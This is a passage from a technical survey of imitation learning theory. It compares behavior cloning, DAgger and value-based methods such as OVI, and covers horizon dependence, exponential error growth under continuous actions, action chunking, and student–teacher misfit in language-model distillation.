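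If none of the n training episodes starts in the rare state, the learner has to guess what to do there. Suppose the probability of starting in that state is 1/n. The learner then sees no such episode about 37% of the time, and half of its guesses are wrong, so its expected loss is about 0.18·T/n. An interactive expert could give the right action, but the learner can't reach that state to ask. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either. DAgger's bound looks best on problems like this one, where the recoverability constant μ is 1.

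The comparison with DAgger depends on the policy class. For a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss, the bound is μ times the sum over steps of log|Πₜ|/n, where Πₜ is the set of rules the class allows at step t. With a separate policy for each step, the sum equals log|Π|/n, so interaction replaces R with μ, which can make the bound much smaller. With parameters shared across steps, each term can be as large as log|Π|/n, so the bound can reach μT·log|Π|/n, which improves on cloning's T·log|Π|/n only if μ is well below 1.

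Many robotics studies have nevertheless found that DAgger and its relatives outperform cloning. Foster and colleagues see no contradiction, because those studies usually didn't isolate the effect of the loss function, and several of them trained with other losses. The lower bound also concerns the worst case over all policy classes, and interaction can still help on particular problems. They construct three examples:

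- The expert's behaviour at the first of two steps is random and very complicated, but any mistake there is easy to correct at the second. Cloning has to learn the complicated part, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a handful of episodes.
- In a similar problem, the learner sees the values of the expert's actions as well as the actions themselves. AggreVaTe can use them to learn quickly, but the same values attached to recordings don't help.
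- One state, which the expert never visits, reveals which of two experts the learner is facing. A learner that goes there on purpose needs very few episodes. DAgger doesn't seek the state out, so it does no better than the T/n rate.

In the first two examples an episode has only two steps, so the benefit doesn't come from compounding over a long horizon. Foster and colleagues call the constructions somewhat contrived. The lower bound doesn't cover learners that can't represent the expert, and they may also gain from interaction.

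### Experts who choose at random

The argument from ρ fails if the expert acts randomly. If an expert chooses each of 100 actions by coin toss, two copies of it will almost certainly choose differently at some step, so even a perfect imitator has ρ close to 1.

For such experts, Foster and colleagues return to the learner-state form of the performance difference lemma. They add up the expert's advantages along a trajectory. Under the expert's own policy this sum has mean 0 and variance σ², the quantity introduced earlier with the signed recoverability constant μ̃. If the learner's trajectory distribution is close to the expert's, the sum can't have a very different mean under the learner, and the difference is of order √(σ²·D²). A single trajectory could still have an enormous sum. The proof shows that under the expert the sum rarely exceeds R by more than a logarithmic factor, and it cuts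 off the trajectories on which it does. The result, up to logarithmic factors, is a gap of order

√( σ² · log|Π| / n ) + R · log|Π| / n.

A deterministic expert has σ² = 0, which leaves only the second term. In general, σ² is at most the variance of the total reward, and so at most R². With sparse rewards, the bound therefore still has no explicit dependence on T. With dense rewards, the bound can be of order T·√(log|Π|/n), in which case the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss in points grows as T². If μ̃ stays fixed as T grows, σ² is at most μ̃²T, and the number needed grows only linearly in T.

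A single coin toss shows where the slower rate comes from. Suppose the expert's first step is a choice between an action worth 100 points in total and one worth nothing, each taken with probability ½. From 10,000 recordings, a learner can estimate that probability to within about half a percentage point, so its expected score is off by about 0.5 points. The formula gives the same figure, since σ² is 2,500 and √(2,500/10,000) is 0.5.

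The learner is as likely to overshoot as to undershoot, so its average loss over many datasets can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues note that earlier work on small tabular problems had achieved a 1/n rate for this average. Their own lower bound concerns individual datasets. For any σ² between T and T², they construct a problem on which every algorithm, interactive or not, has at least a one-in-eight chance of a loss of order √(σ²/n).

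Language modeling is the most familiar case of cloning a random expert. Training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) is log-loss cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that models trained this way must accumulate errors over long outputs. For a task scored 0 or 1, the bound depends on the output's length only through D². Foster and colleagues therefore expect any accumulation to come from whatever keeps D² from being small, such as the architecture, the data or the optimization, rather than from next-token prediction itself. The theorem doesn't determine how large D² is for a real model. If long outputs are harder to learn, D² will grow with length, and so will the loss.

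### Four experiments with varying horizons

Unlike the 2021 tests, the experiments by Foster and colleagues varied the horizon. In each task, they recorded a trained neural network as the expert. The learner started from random weights but had the same architecture, so the policy class contained the expert. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon, so a flat curve in their plots means that the unscaled loss grows linearly with the horizon.

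| Task | What the learner does | Effect of a longer horizon on the scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | controls the joints of a simulated walker | little or none |
| Beamrider | plays an Atari game from screen images | slight decrease |
| Car | changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | slight increase |
| Bracket matching | closes a sequence of open brackets in the right order | clear increase |

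For Walker2d and Beamrider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the task was equally difficult at every length. Foster and colleagues suggest that results on Beamrider improved at longer horizons because longer episodes contain more examples. A bound based only on the number of trajectories doesn't reflect this.

In the bracket task, a small transformer had to complete a sequence of three kinds of brackets, and it earned 1 point only if the whole sequence was valid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss rose with the number of brackets the model had to add. The introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of the horizon, which doesn't fit the paper's later results.

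Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer sequences need a more complex expert, so the relevant policy class grows with T even though the steps share parameters. As a rough measure of complexity, they took the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert network's weight matrices. This number rose with the horizon in the bracket task and much less in the car task, in line with the losses. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across two tasks, and the weight norms are only a proxy for how hard the expert's policy is to learn.

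Training with mean squared error did about equally well on Walker2d and the car task, so the experiments also don't show that the logarithmic loss caused the flat curves. The choice of loss mattered more for how well the validation loss predicted performance. On Walker2d with 500 steps and 500 demonstrations, the logarithmic validation loss tracked the reward closely during training. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards, though an estimate of the Hellinger distance still predicted the reward well.

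The deterministic theorem also guarantees almost nothing on Walker2d, because the task's actions are continuous. Two controllers almost never output exactly the same numbers, so ρ is close to 1 for any learner that hasn't recovered the expert's policy exactly. The bound Rρ then allows the learner to lose nearly all the reward, although in practice it lost little.

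## Why can cloning fail exponentially when actions are continuous?

With continuous actions, every bound based on how often the learner and expert disagree becomes nearly useless, as the log-loss bound did on Walker2d. Suppose the expert steers at 10 degrees and the learner at 10.001 degrees in every state. The error rate ε is then 1. For T = 100, εT² is 10,000 points and the whole-trajectory bound Rρ is 100 points, the maximum total reward, so neither bound rules out losing all of it.

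*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner estimating a function on the interval from 0 to 1, knowing only that its slope never exceeds 1. With n exact samples, the learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but its chance of being exactly right at a new point can still be zero, however large n is.

It makes more sense to measure how far apart the actions are. Suppose that moving an action by a small distance changes the learner's Q-value by at most L times that distance. The expert-state form of the performance difference lemma then gives

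J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ L · 𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ‖π(sₜ) − π_E(sₜ)‖ ],

where ‖·‖ is distance. If L is 5 and the actions differ by 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the learner loses at most 0.5 points. However, L depends on how the learner behaves after a small deviation, and it can grow exponentially with T.

### An error that grows by a fixed factor

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x that a controller has to keep at 0. With a growth factor of 1.2, it evolves as

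xₜ₊₁ = ±1.2·xₜ + uₜ,

where u is the action. The sign is the same at every step. The expert knows it and can cancel any deviation in one step, but the learner doesn't know it. The expert's x is always 0 in the recordings, so they never show a correction.

Suppose a slightly wrong earlier action leaves the learner at x = 0.001. Near 0, any smooth policy that outputs u = 0 at x = 0 is approximately u = kx for some k. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.2 + k or by −1.2 + k, depending on the sign. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is 1.2 or more in size. With k = 0, the error is 0.006 after 10 steps, 0.04 after 20 and about 1 after 38. Halving the initial error delays this growth by only about four steps.

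If each step instead multiplied deviations by 0.8, the learner could make a new error of 0.001 at every step and its total deviation would never exceed 0.005.

### The exponential lower bound

In this example, x diverges if nobody controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues' main result is more surprising because it covers systems that settle down without control. They assume that the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both when the controller does nothing and when the expert is in control. The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth. The learner has n recordings but doesn't know the dynamics.

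The bound applies to what they call simple policies. Such a policy looks only at the current state, its average action varies smoothly, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems on which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to order εₙ. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family leads to a loss of at least order

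min{ 1.05^T · εₙ, c },

where c depends on how sharply the policy may bend. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. The loss itself can't exceed the range of the rewards, so what grows exponentially is the accuracy the learner needs. If εₙ falls as 1/n, an episode with 100 more steps takes 131 times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same.

The result holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, so it covers offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without practice, even if the learner knows the reward. It doesn't cover methods that practise in the environment, such as GAIL. A learner that knew the dynamics could also avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

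### How imitation makes a stable system unstable

The proof uses two systems with two coordinates each. For one setting of the construction's parameter, they are

system A: x₁ becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes −0.75x₁ + u₂;

system B: x₁ becomes −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes u₂.

With no control, both systems return to 0. In system A, x₁ alone would grow by half at every step, but it also changes x₂, which pushes x₁ back toward 0. The expert's action u₁ includes −0.75x₂, which cancels this push, so the expert has to stabilize x₁ directly by adding −1.5x₁ in system A or 0.875x₁ in system B.

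The relevant recordings start with x₁ = 0, so they show how the expert cancels x₂ but not how it corrects x₁. A learner that copies the cancellation removes the system's own brake and has to guess a correction, a·x₁. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives a factor of 1.1875 in size in both. An error of 0.001 in x₁ grows to about 0.97 in 40 steps. (The initial error comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.)

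Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

If the uncontrolled system can be unstable, no offline algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it returns. The lower bound is of order min{2^T · εₙ, 1}, provided the number of state dimensions is at least of order log T. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves an exponential lower bound for offline learners when noise corrupts the expert's actions, so continuous actions aren't the only possible cause.

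### Policies and data that escape

A policy can solve the one-dimensional problem if it drops any one of the conditions for a simple policy. It can alternate between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x. The wrong choice multiplies the error by 2.4 and the right one sets it to 0, so an initial error of 0.001 never exceeds 0.0024. A policy with memory can infer the sign from its first step. A policy can also choose between the two corrections at random. The chance that the error is still nonzero after ten steps is then only 1 in 1,024, but in that case it will have grown to more than 6.

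Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a version of the stable construction. As training with plain cloning continued, the policy's validation error fell but its performance in the system got worse. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and executing several actions at a time prevented the exponential growth in error. Random actions outperformed all the learned policies because the system settles down by itself.

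Suitable data can also prevent this exponential failure. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction around its usual path, the data include its corrections when it deviates from that path. The loss of a cloned smooth policy is then at most of order T times its error on the expert's states, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. This holds even if the uncontrolled system is unstable, as long as the expert stabilizes it.

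### Rounding actions to a finite set

Many robot models divide each action's range into bins and predict a bin, as a language model predicts a token. The learner can then match the expert exactly, so cloning with a logarithmic loss works again. But the robot executes a rounded action, and the rounding error can compound.

Cao and Xie (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. They assume that the effects of action errors fade exponentially, that the policy class contains the rounded expert, and that each policy gives the bins similar probabilities in nearby states. In the table, ε_q is the average distance between a stochastic expert's action and its rounded version.

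| | Error from limited data | Error from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, upper bound | T·√(log∣Π∣/n) | T²·ε_q |
| Cloning with a learned model, upper bound | T·√((log∣Π∣ + log∣M∣)/n) | T·ε_q |
| Any offline method, lower bound | T/√n | T·ε_q |

Plain cloning therefore has the best possible dependence on T in its data term, but its rounding term is larger than the lower bound by a factor of T. If a steering range from −1 to 1 is divided into 256 equal bins, ε_q is at most 0.0039. At that maximum, with T = 100, T²ε_q is 39 and Tε_q is 0.39.

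The version with a learned model closes this gap. It starts from the real initial state, simulates a whole episode in its model, and executes the simulated actions without observing the real states. M is the class of candidate models, and learning one that stays accurate over many steps may be difficult. The match with the lower bound isn't exact, because the lower bound comes from problems where the effect of the first action persists. The lower bound also assumes that the policy for each step uses only data up to that step.

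For a deterministic expert, the data terms improve to T·log|Π|/n for plain cloning and T/n for the lower bound. With equal bins, the T² term also disappears if the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state. Learned rounding schemes are riskier than equal bins. Cao and Xie construct a stable system where such a scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's data but loses a constant amount of reward per step when deployed, even with unlimited data. Equal bins avoid this because they limit the error for every action, including those the expert rarely takes.

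### Executing several actions at once

Action chunking means predicting a sequence of actions and executing several of them before looking at the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can remove the exponential growth in error if the uncontrolled system is stable.

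Suppose a deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step while the robot follows a fixed sequence, but each new plan can amplify it fivefold. If the robot replans at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 4 per step. If it replans every eight steps, the factor per eight-step chunk is 5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.84, so the deviation shrinks. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the amplification. Zhang and colleagues show that, with long enough chunks, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon T. The proof also assumes that the learned policy is stable in the dynamics it implicitly predicts.

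The robot has to execute the sequence as well as predict it. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Low-level controllers that track the commanded hand position probably helped by making the arm stable. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controllers, chunking performed very poorly.

### What long action sequences fix in practice

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests that chunking succeeds mainly for a different reason. People use memory when they demonstrate a task, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. A person may pause before inserting a part, but two frames don't show how long the robot has been waiting. With chunking, the robot executes a long sequence of actions, which commits it to finishing what it started.

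The study compared human demonstrators with automated experts that act only on what the policy can also see. Policies trained on human data did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions before replanning, while those trained on data from the automated experts did best when they replanned at or near every step. On a furniture assembly task, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert restored the advantage of longer action sequences.

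Compounding error mattered most when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert on the furniture task, executing four actions at a time worked best, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections changed the best number of actions only slightly. Both tests used a single task, so compounding error may matter more on other tasks.

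Giving the policy more frames had a larger effect. The table shows success rates for two real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per setting.

| Frames the policy sees | Dispense one pill: 2 actions at a time | 8 at a time | Slip paper into a bag: 2 actions at a time | 8 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that human memory matters, but gives compounding error a larger role. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at every step from an observation several steps old did at least as well as chunking. This policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so chunking's advantage on these tasks can't come from making fewer decisions. Old observations help because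 they don't yet contain the policy's latest errors. In other settings a fixed delay wasn't enough, but choosing the delay at random matched chunking, which Lazzati and colleagues compare to averaging over an ensemble of policies.

The stability that the chunking theorem requires may also be uncommon. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, slightly altered single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the resulting deviations. The deviations clearly shrank in only a few states and clearly grew in more, but most states gave no clear result. Replanning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. The growth was modest compared with the theoretical examples. On three of the tasks, the median rates of 0.009 to 0.017 per step amount to 24% to 50% growth over 24 steps, whereas a factor of 1.2 per step gives a 79-fold increase.

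### Recording the expert's corrections

If the uncontrolled system is unstable, the learner needs data that show how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues collect such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them, while recording the actions the expert intended. In the one-dimensional example, the noise pushes x away from 0, and the learner can then infer the sign from the expert's next action.

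Half of the demonstrations in the theorem have no noise. Noisy trajectories alone can leave an error that better training doesn't remove, because in a nonlinear system they may drift away from the expert's usual path. With both kinds of demonstrations, the squared trajectory error is at most of order T/σ² times the squared error on the demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert that stabilizes the system. Equal noise in every direction is enough, because the noise spreads the states most in the directions where errors grow fastest.

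On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data before training. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for delicate robotic work.

On-policy correction gets the same information by asking the expert about states the learner has reached. At x = 0.001, a single answer reveals the sign. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) analyses this approach for controlling a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Cloning errors can grow exponentially with time in this setting, but they grow at most polynomially if the learner's error on its own trajectories is small. This guarantee holds only for a limited time, which lengthens as the training error falls.

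## What changes when the learner cannot represent the expert, or the expert errs?

The guarantee for log-loss cloning assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and that the recordings show the behaviour the learner should match. Both assumptions often fail in practice. A small language model may be unable to write like its much larger teacher, and a teacher that picks its words partly at random makes mistakes the learner should not copy. Either failure could explain why interactive methods often beat cloning, although they have no advantage in worst-case theory.

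### When the student can copy the teacher

A language model can learn from a teacher by supervised fine-tuning, which clones the teacher's written answers, or by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a case where the student could represent the teacher. They improved a base model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student could therefore reach the teacher's exact weights.

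The tasks were Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two collections of mathematics problems. On all of them, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Fine-tuning on answers from a source the student couldn't represent fell well short of that source. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, the source was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of them. Students trained on its answers also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while students with the matched teacher lost at most 0.5 points.

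The experiment shows that cloning can be enough, but it is weaker evidence that misfit explains the advantage of interaction. Zhang and colleagues didn't run on-policy distillation with the mismatched teachers in this comparison, so we can't tell whether interaction would have closed the gap. The matched teacher was also probably easy to copy, because it started from the student's weights and the reinforcement learning penalized large departures from them.

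### How misfit weakens the cloning guarantee

If no policy in the class equals the expert's, more data can't bring the distance D² between the two trajectory distributions down to zero. The best one can hope for is a bound of the form

D²(learner) ≤ C_app · min over π in Π of D²(π) + C_est · log|Π|/n,

where C_app measures how much the learner loses relative to the best available policy. Ordinary log-loss cloning can't guarantee any finite C_app.

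Suppose an expert makes one decision, taking action a with probability 0.999 and b with probability 0.001. The learner can either always take a or toss a fair coin between a and b. Always taking a is much closer to the expert, with a D² of 0.001 compared with 0.54 for the coin. But it gives b a probability of zero, so if b appears even once in the recordings, its logarithmic loss is infinite and cloning selects the coin. The probability of this is 10% with 100 recordings, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000, so more data makes cloning more likely to select the worse policy.

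In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found an estimator that uses only recordings and keeps C_app constant at any horizon, but it is too slow to run on large policy classes. They also showed that a more robust version of next-token prediction reduces C_app to order T, up to logarithmic factors, and that no objective of this type can do better. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm of any type can keep C_app close to constant for one simple family of sequence models.

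An objective that adds up losses token by token can introduce a factor of T. For example, suppose episodes last 100 steps, student A errs at every step in one episode out of 1,000, and student B errs once in one episode out of 20. A averages 0.1 mistakes per episode and B averages 0.05, so the sum favours B even though B departs from the expert in 50 times as many episodes.

When the learner cannot represent the expert, the cloning bound therefore depends on the horizon again, even if the steps share parameters. This still doesn't explain why interaction helps, because the slow estimator needs only recordings, and Zhang and colleagues note that Rohatgi and colleagues establish no computational advantage for interactive methods.

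The answer depends on how misfit is measured. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) reports that later work found a constant C_app for ordinary next-token training when the measure is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(P_E/P_π) over the expert's trajectories. That result requires every student to give the expert's actions a reasonable probability. In the example above, the policy that always takes a has an infinite forward divergence, so the coin is the right choice by that measure, however badly it performs.

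### A poor match can still be a good policy

None of these distances depends on the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 answers from each model to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Difference between teacher and student | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Distribution of answer lengths | 30.0 |
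| Share of answers containing "wait" | 29.1 |
| Share containing "thus" | 24.9 |
| Share containing "maybe" | 23.3 |
| Accuracy | 5.5 |

The total variation distance between the two models' answers is at least 30 points, since it can't be smaller than the difference in lengths alone. A guarantee based on that distance therefore allows a loss of 30 points or more, while the student loses 5.5.

The effect of the misfit depends on whether it lies in a direction that affects the reward. In an example from the same paper, an action is a point (x, y) in the plane, and it earns 1 if y is at least 0. The expert's points scatter around (−2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. One student can move its centre only along the line x = 0. Its closest centre to the expert's is (0, 2), where it succeeds 97.7% of the time, as often as the expert. Another student can move its centre only along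 y = x. Its closest centre to the expert's is (0, 0), where it succeeds half the time, although it would almost always succeed with a centre of (5, 5).

Reward matching can take into account that some errors do more harm than others. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replaced the requirement that the learner's policy class contain the expert with a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. For any policy the learner might hold and any candidate reward, the class must contain another policy that captures nearly all the improvement available from better single actions on the expert's states. Under this condition, reward matching with expert resets avoids compounding errors. Suppose a car handles too poorly to hold the expert's line beside a ditch. Cloning may treat a drift towards the ditch the same as an equal drift away from it, but a learner that practises driving can find out which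 does more harm.

### Missing answers at a horizon of one

Misfit can make recordings uninformative even when there is only one decision. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem in which the expert almost always gives a correct answer that the student can't produce. The student can choose between two other answers, only one of which is correct. The expert gives that one with probability 1/C and never gives the wrong one. They prove that every learner restricted to recordings then loses at least on the order of

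min{ 1, C · log|Π|/n }.

C is the largest ratio between the best student's probability for an answer and the expert's. If C is 1,000 and the learner has 1,000 recordings of a question, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows the correct one of the student's two possible answers. The learner then has to guess between the two, so it is wrong about 18% of the time overall. If it could ask the expert to score both answers, a single query would be enough, because the expert gives the wrong one a probability of zero.

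This example has only one decision, so errors cannot compound over later states. A DAgger-style query wouldn't help, because asking the expert for its action on the same question only produces another recording. The advantage comes entirely from the expert's evaluation of the learner's own answer. An offline learner would gain just as much here if each recording listed the expert's probabilities for all three answers.

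Scores can also mislead, because an expert may give low probability to a correct answer in an unfamiliar style. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's score for an answer into three parts: c times the reward, a remainder h that reflects other preferences, and a term that depends only on the question. If a student's average score is within ε of the highest possible, its reward is at most (ε + δ)/c below the best student's, where δ bounds how much higher h can be for the chosen student than for the best one. The bound is small if the expert's scores mostly track correctness, or if the student can't act on the expert's other preferences. For example, an expert's preference for very short proofs may do little harm if every student that solves the problem needs a long one.

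To test this idea, they distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers separately into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average accuracy on the AIME rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The estimated bound was also much smaller for the Skywork teacher. But the estimate used the rewards of 162 checkpoints saved during these same training runs, so it doesn't help anyone choose a teacher in advance.

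### OVI, an on-policy Q method that doesn't need the expert's policy

Viano and colleagues approach misfit by changing what the learner has to represent. Their algorithm OVI, as mentioned earlier, needs a class of Q-functions that contains Qᴱ but not a policy class that contains the expert. It builds the policy for each step of the episode in turn:

1. The learner runs the policies it has already built for steps 1 to t − 1 and asks the expert for its action in each state it reaches at step t.
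2. The policy for step t starts by giving every action the same probability.
3. The discriminator picks the function Q that most favours the expert's answers over the current policy, by maximizing the sum of Q(sᵢ, expert's action) − Q(sᵢ, π) over the collected states sᵢ.
4. The learner multiplies the probability of each action a in each state s by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
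5. After K repetitions of steps 3 and 4, the policy for step t is the average of the K policies along the way.

The proof combines two facts. First, the discriminator can choose Qᴱ, so the function it chooses shows at least as large a gap between learner and expert as Qᴱ does, apart from sampling error. Second, step 4 runs a no-regret algorithm separately in each state, so over many repetitions it does nearly as well in each state as the expert's choice of action. The Q-functions define the learner's action probabilities in every state, including states it has never seen, so no separate policy network has to imitate the expert.

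A Q-function can be much simpler than the policy it belongs to. For example, a robot's camera may also show a television in the background, and the expert may choose between equally good movements according to what is on the screen. A policy class has to include every way of making that choice. The television affects neither the reward nor the robot's later states, so the Q-function doesn't need to depend on it. Viano and colleagues construct a family of similar problems in which any policy class that contains every expert is exponentially large, while a single two-dimensional class of Q-functions is enough. The tasks are easy, since one fixed action is optimal in all of them.

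If the expert is optimal, one can also turn any policy class that contains the expert's policy into a class of Q-functions that is no larger. Each function gives the highest value to every action its policy ever takes and zero to the rest. The function built from the expert's policy isn't exactly Qᴱ, but OVI still works. The construction fails for experts who aren't optimal. Suppose an expert takes an action worth one point 90% of the time and a worthless one 10% of the time. Both actions receive the same value, so the learner chooses each half the time and earns 0.4 points less per step than the expert.

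### How many questions OVI asks

To bring the imitation gap below α points, OVI needs on the order of

T⁵ · Q_max⁴ · log|A| · log|𝒬| / α⁴

expert answers, up to further logarithmic factors. Here 𝒬 is the class of Q-functions, |A| is the number of actions, and Q_max is the largest possible total reward. The size of the policy class doesn't appear, and neither does the recoverability constant μ.

| Version | Expert answers | Episodes of practice | Drawback |
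|---|---|---|---|
| OVI | T⁵Q_max⁴/α⁴ | T⁵Q_max⁴/α⁴ | slow rate in α |
| OVI+ | T³Q_max²/α² | T⁵Q_max⁴/α⁴ | still needs much practice |
| Q-OVI | T³Q_max²/α² | order 1/α² in α | has to enumerate the Q-functions |

For T = 100, Q_max = 1 and α = 0.1, the powers in the bounds alone give 10¹⁴ answers for OVI and 10⁸ for OVI+. With dense rewards, Q_max can equal T, and doubling the horizon then multiplies OVI's bound by 512. The theorem therefore doesn't support the old claim that interaction improves the dependence on the horizon. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that policy-based methods have better horizon dependence and leave open whether value-based methods can match it.

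Knowing the reward isn't enough to replace Qᴱ. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward exactly and still needs on the order of |S|/α episodes, even with an interactive expert. The learner knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so it has to find that out separately for each starting state. The reward-matching bound 2εT doesn't account for these episodes either.

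### Why recordings aren't enough for the same learner

A two-step example shows why OVI has to interact. A car starts at a junction where left and right are equally good for an expert. The left road is easy, but the right road has a fork where only one turn is correct, and two candidate Q-functions differ on which. The expert always goes left, so the recordings never include the fork. Both Q-functions give left and right the same value, so a learner that computes its probabilities from them goes right half the time. It then has to guess at the fork and is wrong half the time, for a total loss of ¼. No number of recordings would reduce this loss, but a single query to the expert at the fork would identify the correct turn.

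Viano and colleagues prove such a lower bound for every offline method that derives its policy from Q-values in this way, which includes IQ-Learn.

Cloning solves the single junction by copying the left turn. But if there are many junctions and the expert's safe direction varies between them without a pattern, the cloner has to memorize each direction separately. By Viano and colleagues' main lower bound, any offline algorithm needs on the order of |S|/α recordings on some problems, even with only two candidate Q-functions and a horizon of 2. An offline value-based method can succeed if the expert's own states happen to cover those the learner will reach, but Viano and colleagues don't consider this coverage easy to obtain.

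DAgger also learned slowly in a simulation of this kind, because it was trained to reproduce the expert's arbitrary choices. OVI's loss fell much faster, but its trajectory distribution got no closer to the expert's.

### The experiment with shrinking networks

Viano and colleagues trained experts for four small control tasks, including CartPole and Acrobot, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners' networks also had two hidden layers, but with between 2 and 64 units in each. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received ten rounds of answers. They repeated each setting with 50 random seeds.

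With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI was the best method at every size and still did well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns Q-functions, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. As the theory predicts, combining interaction with Q-functions (OVI) worked better with small networks than interaction alone (DAgger) or Q-functions alone (SPOIL).

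The experiment used an approximation of OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Network width is only a rough measure of misfit. In the version the theorem covers, the final policy combines up to K Q-functions at each step, so a small Q-network doesn't necessarily mean a small policy.

### Q-value matching for language models

Nobody has yet shown whether OVI works for distilling language models, but it would make the search manageable for long answers. An earlier method by Joshi and colleagues treats a whole answer as one action, so it has to search among |A|^T possible answers, where |A| is the vocabulary size and T is the answer length. OVI would choose one token at a time, but it needs an interactive teacher and a network that can predict the value of a partly written answer.

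*Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (Jia, 2024) had already applied both Q games to language models. The off-policy game compares teacher and student on text from a fixed dataset, and the on-policy game compares them on text the student generates. Because the teacher's probabilities are available for every token, the program can compute the average of the discriminator's function under the teacher, f(s, π_E), exactly instead of estimating it from one sampled token.

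Jia reported better results than earlier distillation methods on both general instruction-following and specific tasks. These results show that adversarial Q-functions are usable at this scale, but they don't test OVI's guarantee, since the student is still a policy network of limited size.

### When the expert's recordings contain mistakes

The other explanation for the success of interaction keeps the assumption that the learner can represent the expert, but adds noise to the expert's actions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* uses the model

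π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π_E(a | s) + η · ν(a | s),

where π_E is the clean expert, ν is a distribution of mistakes and η is the probability of drawing from it. The learner observes only π_η but wants to perform as well as π_E. This could describe a good reasoning model that occasionally samples a wrong token.

The noisy expert acts on its own mistakes when it makes the recordings, so the noise affects which states are recorded as well as their labels. With η = 0.05 and T = 100, only 0.6% of recordings contain no noisy step. If a single wrong action makes a late state on the clean expert's path unreachable, few recordings include that state. An interactive learner that has learned the early steps can go to that state itself and query the expert there as often as it likes. Each answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the episode's length.

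Offline, the bound on the distance from the clean expert is of order

(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−T−2) · log|Π|/n.

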